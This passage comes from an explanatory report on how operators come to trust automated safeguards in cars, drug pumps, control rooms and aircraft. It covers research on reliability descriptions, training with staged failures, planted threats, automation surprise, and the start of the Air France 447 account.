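These small differences in wording seem to have affected whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel. During a 45-minute drive on public roads, the odds that a driver had both hands off the wheel most of the time were 3.1 times as high after the high-capability description as after the low-capability one. If 20% of drivers would otherwise have done this, that would raise the share to about 44%. The car's actual capability made no significant difference. The evidence for an effect of wording is fairly weak, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.0 (no effect) to 9.3. The two groups also had similar numbers of driving samples in which hands never left the wheel, with 66 from drivers who had heard the low-capability description and 63 from those who had heard the high-capability one.

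The drivers then moved to a test track, where the researchers asked them to text or watch videos on some laps. On the seventh lap, without warning, either a safety driver in the back seat secretly steered the car over the edge of the lane, or the vehicle ahead swerved away, revealing a slower one. Drivers who had heard the high-capability description again had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel just beforehand. But the description had no significant effect on how long they took to deal with the emergency. In 13 cases, the driver had not reacted when the experimenter intervened after six seconds.

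Körber and his colleagues found that the introduction affected how drivers responded to an emergency, but the Virginia researchers did not find this effect. One likely reason is that the two Virginia descriptions were more alike, since both mentioned worn lane markings and said the driver might need to step in. Most of the Virginia drivers (62 of 96) also had at least one hand on the wheel when the emergency began, so the description was less able to change their response.

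On the test track, drivers with the more capable steering looked away from the road more if they had been accurately told how capable it was. The difference was 6.4 percentage points, or about one second in every fifteen. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, found a similar pattern in a simulator study of 30 people. Those who used a more reliable driving system trusted it more but were less aware of what was happening around them. Telling operators truthfully that a safeguard is very reliable may therefore reduce their checking unless the same statement makes clear what they still have to do.

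### How long a first description lasts

Experience with a system corrects some false beliefs about it. In a simulator study summarised by Russell and colleagues, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control: a correct one, an idealised one that left out possible failures, or one that included problems that would never occur. As people used the system, those who had been misinformed came to understand it more accurately. But correcting their beliefs took more mental effort, and they reported less trust and acceptance than those given the correct description. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) also found that a simple introductory statement had lasting effects on how people perceived automation.

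Experience corrects a belief only if it includes the relevant events. Someone who uses cruise control in a simulator for an hour can encounter several of its limits, but an operator whose safeguard fails once in nine years may never see a failure that their introduction to the safeguard left out. The first description of a rare failure may be the only information the operator ever gets about it.

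Experience can also create a false belief that an accurate description would have prevented. In a 2012 simulator study by Itoh, also summarised by the Virginia researchers, some drivers expected adaptive cruise control to brake for a stationary vehicle, which it could not do. Itoh suggested that they expected this because they had repeatedly seen it slow down behind vehicles that were coming to a stop. The two situations look much alike to a driver. A description of a safeguard's limits should therefore mention the cases it cannot handle that most resemble the ones it can, because operators will assume it covers them.

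### Expecting perfection and expecting too little

An operator who expects a safeguard to be perfect may abandon it after a single error. In the spacecraft experiment, trust fell sharply when the diagnostic aid first failed. Li and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that minor errors may lower trust only a little, while an error that causes a crash lowers it much more. If trust does not recover, drivers may ignore the system or disable it. A driver who switches off automatic braking after one needless stop loses its help in real emergencies.

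Something similar happened to the Patriot force as a whole. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck. The restriction may have been reasonable with friendly aircraft overhead, but if commanders had known about the misclassification earlier, they could have chosen a narrower one in advance.

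Trust does not always collapse after an error. DEKRA, a German vehicle-testing company, reported in 2024 on a study in which an automated car asked some people to take over for no good reason. Their trust did not fall significantly more than that of people who received an understandable warning, although trust in the system's reliability fell overall. In the Virginia study, ratings of trust did not drop significantly after the emergency and rose over the whole session. That is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had explained the staged event before drivers filled in the questionnaire. The drivers therefore had little reason to blame the car for what a person in the back seat had done. How trust changes during use was still not fully understood when Kraus et al. (2019) studied it in *The More You Know*.

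Operators lose protection if they ignore a good safeguard because a trainer has made it sound worse than it is. A cautious trainer might still prefer to undersell it given these results, since nobody in Körber's trust-lowered group hit the obstacle. An older experiment on collision warnings, by Bliss and Acton (2003), also shows some benefit from low expectations. Drivers who were told beforehand that their alarms would be right only half the time checked their mirrors more deliberately before swerving, and had fewer collisions, than those told to expect perfect alarms. But they also responded to alarms less often. Ignoring some alarms made sense in that experiment because the alarms really were unreliable, which isn't true of a good safeguard.

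Understating a safeguard's reliability also makes the trainer less credible. Suppose a trainer says that a dose check misses one error in ten when it actually misses one in 1,000. If the operators see it catch 50 errors in a row, they have good reason to think the trainer was wrong, because the chance of such a run at the stated rate is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They may then also disbelieve the trainer's warning about the one condition in which the device does fail. An accurate figure avoids this problem and gives operators a reason to keep using the safeguard after its first error, since they knew errors would occur.

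### Why drivers who knew the limits still crashed

Operators can fail to act even after accurate instruction about a safeguard's limits. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid. Some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

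With 76 drivers, the true share could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%. Instruction may still have prevented some crashes, but the finding shows that inattention can't have been the whole problem. The researchers concluded that drivers could see the obstacle but did not understand that they needed to act. The Virginia drivers who did not brake for the slow vehicle may help explain this. Many were watching the road and said afterwards that they had wanted to "see what the car would do." Their cruise control was able to slow down for the vehicle, but someone who waits like this for a safeguard that is about to fail will run out of time to act.

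The warning "the system may not detect stationary objects" describes the machine but doesn't tell the driver what to do, so a driver can remember it and still wait to see whether the system has detected the object ahead. An instruction such as "if you see something stationary in your lane, brake at once, even if the system usually brakes first" gives both the cue and the response, so the driver doesn't have to judge in the moment whether the safeguard has failed. Even this wording doesn't guarantee that the driver will brake, and Victor and colleagues argue that the car itself should make it unmistakable that the driver has to act, or should not depend on the driver at all. Trainees will probably also need to experience some failures in practice before they respond quickly.

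### Choosing the figures

A statement of reliability needs to give operators a number they can apply to the situation in front of them. For example, a hypothetical hospital pump blocks any dose above a limit based on the drug and the patient's weight. Staff test the pump by programming 3,000 overdoses with no patient attached. It accepts nine, so it misses 3 overdoses in 1,000.

That average hides a pattern. In 300 of the tests, staff typed in the patient's weight by hand, sometimes wrongly, and all nine misses occurred among these. In the other 2,700, the pump took the weight from the patient's electronic record and missed nothing. The results should therefore appear separately:

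| Source of the patient's weight | Overdoses tested | Overdoses missed | Miss rate | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic record | 2,700 | 0 | None seen | Up to about 1 in 900 |
| Typed by hand | 300 | 9 | 3 in 100 | About 1 to 6 in 100 |
| All tests | 3,000 | 9 | 3 in 1,000 | About 1 to 6 in 1,000 |

A nurse who hears only the pump's overall reliability figure will trust the pump too much after typing in a weight. The overall figure also depends on how often the testers typed in the weight. If they had done so in half of their tests, the same pump would have appeared five times worse.

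The trainer also has to say what the figure is a percentage of. Suppose that nurses type in a weight for 5,000 doses a year and that one in 500 of these is an overdose, making ten overdoses. If the pump misses 3% of overdoses, it lets through an average of 0.3 a year, so only about one accepted dose in 17,000 is an overdose. The first figure, 3%, shows how far a nurse can count on the pump after making a mistake, while a manager needs the second to decide how many accepted doses somebody should check again. A nurse who hears only "3%" could think that 3% of all doses are dangerous.

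The Patriot figures need the same care. The two shootdowns made up 18% of engagements, but that does not mean the software misclassified 18% of friendly aircraft, since most aircraft that flew past a Patriot unit never became targets. A crew also can't use the 18% to estimate how likely it is that a particular "missile" on the screen is an aircraft. That would require knowing how many objects the software had labelled as missiles and how many of those labels were wrong.

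A safeguard's reliability can be described by its successes or its failures. Li and colleagues cite research in which people reacted more strongly to a negative description than to an equivalent positive one, especially when the stakes were high. "It blocks 97 overdoses in 100" sounds reassuring, while "it lets 3 in 100 through" sounds alarming. A trainer can avoid choosing between them by giving both figures in one sentence.

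### Rewriting "the system prevents overdoses"

A trainer who says "the system prevents overdoses" gives no rate and no conditions. The sentence also implies that a dose must be safe if the pump accepts it, which is the belief that the Therac-25 operator described. The hospital with the invented pump could replace it with this:

> The pump blocks a dose that is above the limit for the drug and the patient's weight. When it took the weight from the patient's record, it blocked all 2,700 overdoses in our tests, though it could still miss as many as 1 in 900. When someone typed in the weight, it missed about 3 overdoses in every 100. It cannot detect that you have chosen the wrong drug or the wrong patient, and it will accept a dose that is below the limit but too high for this patient, for example because of kidney disease. In basic mode it has no limits. Before you press start, compare the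 patient, drug, dose and weight with the prescription. If you typed in the weight, ask a second nurse to work out the dose without looking at the pump. The pump gives no warning when it misses an overdose, so look for a weight on the screen that does not fit the patient, a missing drug name (the pump is in basic mode), or a syringe that is emptying faster than you expected. A patient who becomes unusually drowsy or says that something feels wrong may be receiving too much, even if the screen looks normal. If you see any of these signs, or the pump stops with a message you do not understand, do not restart it. Follow the emergency instructions for that drug and call the doctor.

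The last part lists actions that a supervisor can observe, whereas "remain vigilant" gives a nurse nothing definite to do. It includes a second calculation only where the pump has a known weakness, because nurses would soon start skipping the calculation if the hospital required it for every dose. The hospital would also have to adapt the emergency instructions to each drug, since stopping some infusions suddenly can itself be dangerous.

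The section on signs must include a warning that a miss may produce no sign. The Therac-25's software did not alert the operator when radiation exceeded what the machine's sensors could measure. At a clinic in Marietta, Georgia, a patient told the technician right after treatment that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was not possible. An instruction to treat a patient's complaint as evidence that the safeguard may have failed would have contradicted the technician's belief.

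The statement also needs a date and the pump's software version, and the hospital should withdraw it when an update changes the dose limits or how the pump reads a patient's weight. Repeating all 3,000 tests after such an update would take 50 hours at one minute per test. A hospital that has not run such tests should leave out the figures and tell its nurses that nobody has measured how often the pump misses an overdose.

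## Letting operators meet safeguard failures in training and at work

Operators can learn from an accurate description that a safeguard can fail, but many then watch it work correctly for months. In experiments with simulated control rooms, people checked an automated aid more if they had seen it fail during training than if a trainer had only warned them that it might.

### Warning trainees or showing them a failure

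Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran most of these experiments with the simulated life-support system from the study of 88 students described earlier, in which people can open readings to check an automated aid's diagnosis. In the first experiment, 24 people learned to use the aid. Some were only warned that it might fail, while others also received wrong diagnoses during practice. In the later test, people who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked the aid more thoroughly, though not always completely. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis during the test, 21% of participants, or five people, accepted it (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). Those who accepted it had generally been skipping readings before, and few people who opened every reading they needed made the error. Because so few people made the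 error, the experiment is better evidence that failures in training increase checking than that they prevent errors.

The 88-student experiment gives better evidence on errors. Students who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start were much less likely to accept a later one. Of these students, none of the 22 who then saw 5 correct diagnoses accepted the later error, compared with 2 of the 22 who saw 20. The protection may fade as correct diagnoses accumulate, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

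Several things could explain why experiencing a failure has more effect than a warning. Trainees hear a warning once, and every correct result afterwards gives them a reason to discount it. A failure becomes part of their own experience with the device, so it counters the successes that lead them to check less. It also shows them what a failure looks like, such as a confident diagnosis beside a flow rate that doesn't fit it. Trainees who accept a wrong diagnosis also find out that they were checking less carefully than they thought. The Berlin experiments did not test these explanations separately.

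More forceful instructions do not seem to be a good substitute. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) varied how strongly their instructions encouraged people to feel engaged in a simulated process and accountable for it. When a diagnostic aid failed for the first time, people became significantly worse at diagnosing and managing the fault, with comparatively few differences between the groups.

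### Practising with only one kind of failure

A diagnostic aid can fail to raise an alarm, or it can raise one and name the wrong cause. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested whether experiencing faults that the aid missed would also protect people against its wrong diagnoses. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. Every student first learned to find and repair faults by hand, then heard an explicit warning that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

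During training, the aid diagnosed all ten faults correctly for half the students. For the other half, it missed two and diagnosed the other eight correctly. To make sure students noticed the misses, the experimenters had them record each fault and gave them feedback after every 20 minutes of practice. A failure that nobody points out may therefore have less effect.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when the aid reported nothing wrong, students who had experienced misses opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only heard the warning.

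When the aid missed its first fault, 8 of the 10 students who had only heard the warning (80%) failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state. Only 2 of the 11 who had experienced misses (18%) made this omission error. The size of the benefit is uncertain because 2 errors among 11 people are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. At the second miss, the rates were 22% for the warned students and 18% for those who had experienced misses. The warned students had apparently learned from the first miss, which could have killed people in a real control room.

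The training did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis, which 74% of them accepted, in nearly equal numbers from both groups. By then, the students who had trained with misses had encountered four. Four-fifths of those who accepted the diagnosis had not fully checked it. Students who rejected it had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who accepted it had opened 49%.

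Together, the two Berlin training experiments show that each kind of failure mainly affected the matching kind of check:

| Failure shown in training | Checking while the aid is silent | Checking of the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | More than after a warning alone | No difference |
| Wrong diagnoses | No difference | More than after a warning alone |

The finding that wrong diagnoses did not increase checking during silence comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is the weakest of the four.

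In another experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with either an aid that always worked, one that missed faults or one that misdiagnosed them. A week later, they took a three-hour test. People who had trained with misses showed very high automation bias when the aid misdiagnosed a fault. Training with misses alone may even teach people that the aid is right whenever it reports something, since it always was during their training.

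Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this narrow effect. A trainee who loses trust only in the function that failed has highly specific trust, in Lee and See's sense, and can still rely on the functions that work. But because the effect is narrow, trainers also have to include a failure of every function operators depend on. Trainees on a drug pump might need to encounter an overdose that the pump accepts, a safe dose that it blocks and a wrong patient weight copied from the record.

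### The first failure

The warned students' response to the first missed fault illustrates the first-failure effect, in which people respond especially poorly to a failure after a long run of correct operation. The effect matters more at work than in an experiment, because an operator may meet only one serious failure in several years and so never get a second chance.

Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had people diagnose faults in a simulated process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. The aid then gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Both failures slowed diagnosis and increased workload, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than no advice, which reduced it only a little. This is probably because people without advice knew they still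 had to find an answer, whereas people with wrong advice already seemed to have one.

That ranking may not hold for every safeguard. An operator who receives no advice about a known fault can still start diagnosing it, but a nurse whose pump accepts an overdose without warning has no sign that anything is wrong. Training for interlocks therefore needs to include missed errors as much as wrong advice.

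Manzey and colleagues also measured how often an aid's first wrong diagnosis misleads people who could have found the right one themselves. They divided 56 students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand, and the other three used aids that automated different amounts of the repair. Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked by hand identified the same fault correctly. The error rate did not differ significantly among the three aids.

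Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. But they spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who rejected the diagnosis slowed down when the readings contradicted it. Only requiring trainees to open the right screens would not correct this. Asking them to predict a reading before they open it might help, because they could then compare the two.

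### Whether training can prevent automation bias

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." That seems to conflict with the Berlin results, but Dietrich Manzey co-wrote both the review and the papers reporting the Berlin experiments. In 2012, he and his colleagues cited the review when they suggested that training should take account of the benefits of experiencing failures.

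The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, since none of the experiments eliminated the errors. Two of the 44 students with an early failure still accepted a later wrong diagnosis, and two of 11 students trained with misses still overlooked the next one. But the sentence is too strong if it means that no training can reduce automation bias, because the 88-student experiment found a statistically significant reduction.

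The kind of training also matters. Everyone in the Berlin experiments was told to check the aid, but many accepted its errors anyway, which supports the review's view of instructions. Practice with an aid that always works gives trainees more reason to trust it. The benefit of staging a failure should therefore not be credited to training in general.

The evidence covers only hours or days and comes largely from students. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory studies have to compress effects that normally develop over months or years. The review found automation bias in experts too, so professional experience alone is unlikely to remove it. An organisation can reasonably expect its trained operators to make fewer errors of the kinds they have practised, but it should not assume that they will catch every failure.

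### Rare targets and planted threats

Van Paassen (2024), an aerospace engineer at Delft University of Technology, argues that workplaces introducing AI still need simulation-based training in which automation and equipment fail. But months may pass between simulator sessions, and operators can become less diligent about checking in the meantime. Some organisations therefore also plant failures in ordinary work.

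Research on visual search gives a reason to let operators meet safeguard failures. People often miss a target because they seldom find one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much like X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30%. An operator looking for the few dangerous items that a safeguard has let through faces a similar task.

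In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity made people readier to answer that nothing was there, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep searching well when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) attributed many of the misses to hasty key presses, because people missed far fewer targets when they could correct their previous answer. Letting operators undo an approval may therefore prevent some errors without planted failures.

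The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read only these 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. The added cases were too infrequent to raise the overall rate of cancer in the screening work much, so the study measured the problem but did not test whether adding cases would reduce it.

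Airports routinely plant fake threats using threat image projection. The X-ray system inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener immediately sees a message saying that the threat was artificial if they marked the bag as dangerous, or that they missed a threat if they cleared it. Screeners therefore see more threats, and supervisors get a record of how many each person catches.

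The 2007 search experiments are the best argument for this practice, but they did not test airport screening. Real bombs are so rare that an airport can hardly measure whether planted images make screeners better at finding them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners judged that about a third of a sample of planted images contained visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic situation. The researchers still considered the system useful because the other two-thirds looked realistic. More frequent threats can also make screeners readier to stop harmless bags, which delays passengers. It is plausible that planting images improves detection of real threats, but there is little direct evidence.

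### What planting adds, and what it costs

Suppose a pharmacist reviews prescriptions that dose-checking software has passed, and one in 1,000 contains an overdose the software missed. For every 1,000 real prescriptions, the hospital plants 20 overdoses in prescriptions for fictitious patients.

| Per 1,000 real prescriptions | Without planting | With planting |
|---|---|---|
| Real misses | 1 | 1 |
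| Planted misses | 0 | 20 |
| All misses that the pharmacist meets | 1 | 21 |
| Share of these that are real | 100% | About 5% |

At 200 real prescriptions a day, the pharmacist meets about four misses each working day, up from one a week. But the week's 21 misses are still only about 2% of 1,020 prescriptions, and Wolfe's group counted 1% to 2% as low prevalence. Spreading the planted errors evenly might do little against the low-prevalence effect. The hospital could instead put 20 planted errors among 20 sound prescriptions in a short weekly session with feedback, which would be closer to the retraining that worked in the laboratory. A few planted errors scattered through the week would still show whether the pharmacist was checking at other times.

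Planting also takes time. Suppose that scattered plants raise the share of real misses that the pharmacist catches from 70% to 85%. That is 0.15 more catches per 1,000 prescriptions, or one more in about 6,700. In those 6,700 prescriptions, the pharmacist deals with about 133 plants, which take 4.4 hours at two minutes each. If the pharmacist also becomes more suspicious and queries an extra 1% of sound prescriptions, that adds another 2.2 hours, so each extra catch takes a little under seven hours. A hospital might gladly spend that time to prevent a fatal overdose, but not to catch a harmless error. The catch rates here are invented, so a hospital would need its own figures before deciding.

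### Choosing the failures and telling operators about them

Since practice with one kind of failure may not help with another, planners should list the ways the safeguard can fail and plant each kind of failure that could cause serious harm. Incident reports are a good source of realistic cases. For example, if a pump tends to miss overdoses when someone types in the patient's weight, the planted failures should include cases with typed weights.

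A planted failure must also be harmless if the operator does not catch it. A fictitious prescription needs a separate block to keep it from reaching the dispensing machine, and somebody has to remove it from the records afterwards. A hospital should not switch off protection for a real patient to see whether a nurse notices.

Planted failures should come at irregular times, not only at the start of a shift, when people are more likely to catch them. Some should come during busy periods, unless the work is so critical that an extra task would put someone at risk.

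Operators should know that the organisation plants failures, roughly how many it plants, and how often the safeguard really fails. They don't need to know when the next planted failure will come. Giving them separate figures for real and planted failures partly addresses Bainbridge's worry about lost trust, because they can see that the planted failures don't mean the safeguard is less reliable. In the pharmacy example, operators who didn't know about the planting would infer a failure rate 21 times too high.

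The supervisor should give feedback soon after the operator's decision, especially if the operator missed the planted failure. The supervisor should ask what the operator looked at and what it showed, then point out the evidence that would have revealed the failure. If managers punish operators based on the results, operators have a reason to query anything doubtful, and their scores will rise even if their judgement has not improved.

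### Risks of planted failures

Planted failures may lower operators' trust so much that they ignore a good safeguard. In the 88-student experiment, though, the loss of trust was temporary and was smaller after a second error, while the thorough checking lasted, so the loss may be acceptable. Planted false alarms are riskier than planted misses, because operators who often see needless alarms may respond less to real ones. An organisation that plants false alarms should track how quickly people respond to genuine alarms and stop planting them if responses slow.

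Operators may also learn to recognise the plants. A fictitious patient might have an odd record number, or screeners might see the same stored image of a gun so often that they remember it. Operators' scores would then improve, but they would be no more likely to catch a real failure. To detect this, the organisation can introduce new plants made by different people and compare the results. If operators catch 95% of the old plants but only 70% of equally difficult new ones, they have probably learned what the old plants look like.

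The most dangerous mistake is to treat a real failure as a drill. In the pharmacy example, 20 of every 21 misses are planted, so a pharmacist who assumes that an overdose is a test will usually be right. On 11 September 2001, the day of a planned exercise, air traffic controllers in Boston telephoned the military about a hijacked aircraft, and the person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The 9/11 Commission concluded that the exercise had not slowed the response overall and that the extra staff on duty had, if anything, helped.

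Operators should not have to make that judgement. They should treat every failure as real until the system reveals otherwise, which it should do only after they have taken the first protective step, such as holding the bag or stopping the prescription. If no message appears, the operator continues with the full emergency procedure. A message that identifies a planted threat does not show that the rest of the item is safe. A bag with an artificial gun in its image may also contain a real knife, so the screener has to inspect the bag again after the system removes the planted image.

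## What automation surprise is and what it does to operators

In an automation surprise, an operator discovers that the automation is doing something unexpected or has stopped doing something they relied on. Unlike an operator who expects planted failures, they do not know what kinds of failure to look for, and they have to work out what has happened while the process continues. For example, a nurse might discover that a pump has been running in basic mode, without dose limits, since a colleague restarted it.

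### Cockpit studies of the 1990s

Much of the early research concerned airliners with a flight management system, a set of computers that can fly most of a route. Pilots enter a path with target speeds and altitudes, then select a mode that determines which targets the system follows and how it reaches them. The system also changes modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or strays too far from its target speed.

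Earl Wiener, who studied pilots of automated aircraft in the 1980s, reported that they most often asked "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" In his survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% said that it had modes and features they did not understand.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, followed this up by asking Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe particular surprises. Only 135 of the 887 pilots they contacted replied, so the answers are better evidence of what surprises are like than of how common they are. In 28 reports, the system had changed mode without a command. Most often, pilots had set it to climb or descend at a fixed rate, and it had switched to another mode because that rate was pushing the airspeed out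 of its target range. The aircraft could then climb or descend at a very different rate, although nobody had touched the controls. This mode change was a safeguard and had worked as designed, but it surprised pilots because the displays made it hard to follow.

Other surprises began when the aircraft failed to do something the crew expected. Air traffic control told one crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. They expected the aircraft to start descending at a point the computer had calculated, but because of the unchanged setting it stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew started the descent themselves, the system put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

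Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots on an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours on highly automated aircraft, and six were finishing their training. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but unusual events revealed gaps in their knowledge. Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. If a pilot pulls the throttle levers back below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 did not mention disconnecting it.

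Near the end of the flight, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that the markers for this signal disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The researchers did not time them precisely, but they concluded that removing an indication is probably a poor way to signal a failure. This matters for safeguards because the only sign that one has stopped working may be a missing indication.

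The same researchers watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. A trainee might correctly describe what the automatic throttle does during a normal take-off but be unable to apply this to an abandoned one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. A written test would not detect it, because the trainee can answer correctly when asked but doesn't think of the answer when the situation requires it.

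### How a surprise develops

Sarter and Woods used the term "automation surprises" in their 1993 report, and in 1997 they and Charles Billings made it the title of a handbook chapter. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how such a surprise develops. The crew comes to misunderstand what the automation is doing, perhaps after a typing mistake or an automatic mode change. The displays usually contain the information that would reveal the misunderstanding, but crews generally discover it only when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying straight through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to correct the problem.

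Surprises are most likely when automation acts without having just been given a command, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Each of these makes the others worse. A pilot who understood the modes poorly could still follow a system that clearly announced each change. Thorough knowledge of the system could often let a pilot predict a change that the display barely showed.

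Bainbridge's warning that automatic controls can hide a growing fault applies to autopilots too. If ice builds up more on one wing than on the other, an autopilot can keep correcting for the imbalance until it reaches its limit, and the crew then has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Woods and Sarter compare this with a human co-pilot, who would probably have mentioned that the controls were getting heavy.

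### How often pilots experience surprises

Automation surprises are fairly common in ordinary flying and mostly harmless. *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) used a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots to estimate that a pilot experiences about three a year. Fewer than 10% of the surprises reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. The paper also estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years, or one in every three to nine surprises.

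De Boer and Dekker (2017) analysed the same survey in *Models of Automation Surprise* and found that only one of the surprises damaged an aircraft. Of the pilots who said how they had discovered their latest surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves, 7% had been alerted by a system and 5% had been told by the other pilot. Pilots therefore seem to get little help in discovering that they have misunderstood the automation.

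The respondents were volunteers describing events from memory. Pilots with a striking story may have been more willing to take part, which would make surprises look more common than they are. On the other hand, pilots could not report mode changes that nobody noticed.

At this rate, a pilot would have about 27 automation surprises in nine years, the time in which the operator in the earlier example would meet one safeguard failure. Nearly all would end well, often because the automation corrected itself or the pilot selected another mode. This suggests a problem for training, because the experience could teach pilots to wait and see, as some of the Virginia drivers did when the car ahead of them swerved away. The survey did not test whether pilots learn this.

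### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise often occur together, but they affect people differently. Startle is a brief, largely physical response to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. A bang can startle someone who knew it was coming, and a slow loss of speed can surprise a pilot without startling them.

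Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, combined earlier research on both reactions into a model of how pilots respond to the unexpected. At its centre is the "frame," a mental structure of learned knowledge that guides what a person notices and does. A pilot whose frame is "normal cruise with the autopilot on" expects steady readings and has the routines of cruise flight ready. The model then works as follows:

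1. Something happens that does not fit the frame, such as a sudden change in the speed reading. The pilot experiences this mismatch as surprise.
2. If a small correction to the frame explains the new information, the pilot makes it and carries on. Most of the surprises in the Dutch survey probably ended here.
3. If not, the pilot has to find a different frame. This "reframing" takes effort, because the pilot may have to reason from seldom-used knowledge while keeping several readings in mind.
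4. Stress interferes with that reasoning. A startle sharply increases stress, and it can also make a pilot's control movements less accurate.
5. A pilot who cannot reframe may become confused and lose track of the situation, or may adopt a new frame that is also wrong.

Adopting a wrong frame may be worse than staying confused, because an operator who accepts a wrong explanation may act on it and stop looking for the right one.

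The model also helps explain why people fail to use procedures they know. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, a study by the same group to test part of the model, started from the idea that a pilot recalls a procedure less easily without the right frame. A pilot who has not recognised a stall has no reason to think of the stall procedure, however well they learned it. The trainees with inert knowledge in the 1990s may have had the same difficulty.

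Landman and colleagues illustrated their model with recent incidents and accidents. These examples show that the model can describe such events after the fact, but other descriptions would probably fit too. Simulator experiments, which provide stronger evidence, have found that pilots have more trouble applying learned procedures when an event surprises them.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigation authority, BEA, describes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) how a temporary fault in the speed readings led, within about a minute, to a stall from which the crew never recovered.

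A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. On an Airbus of this type, computers turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following a set of rules that Airbus calls a "law." In normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the point at which the aircraft would stall, but they need reliable speed readings to do this. When the readings disagree, the system changes to alternate law, in which the aircraft still responds to the stick but the pilot can stall it.

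Alternate law is a degraded mode, a state in which a system still runs but some of its safeguards are reduced or off. In this mode, the aircraft had lost a safeguard that corrects the pilot but still had a stall warning, which only warns.

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2 a.m., leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the other had 6,547. According to Flight Safety Foundation's account, which is based on the BEA report, the captain had not explicitly said which of them would replace him. The co-pilot flying had repeatedly expressed concern about the storms ahead.

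By 2:10:05, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the controls changed to alternate law. The co-pilot who was flying said, "I have the controls." He moved the stick rapidly from side to side to level the wings and also pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft began to climb steeply. The stall warning sounded briefly twice, and his colleague asked, "What was that?"

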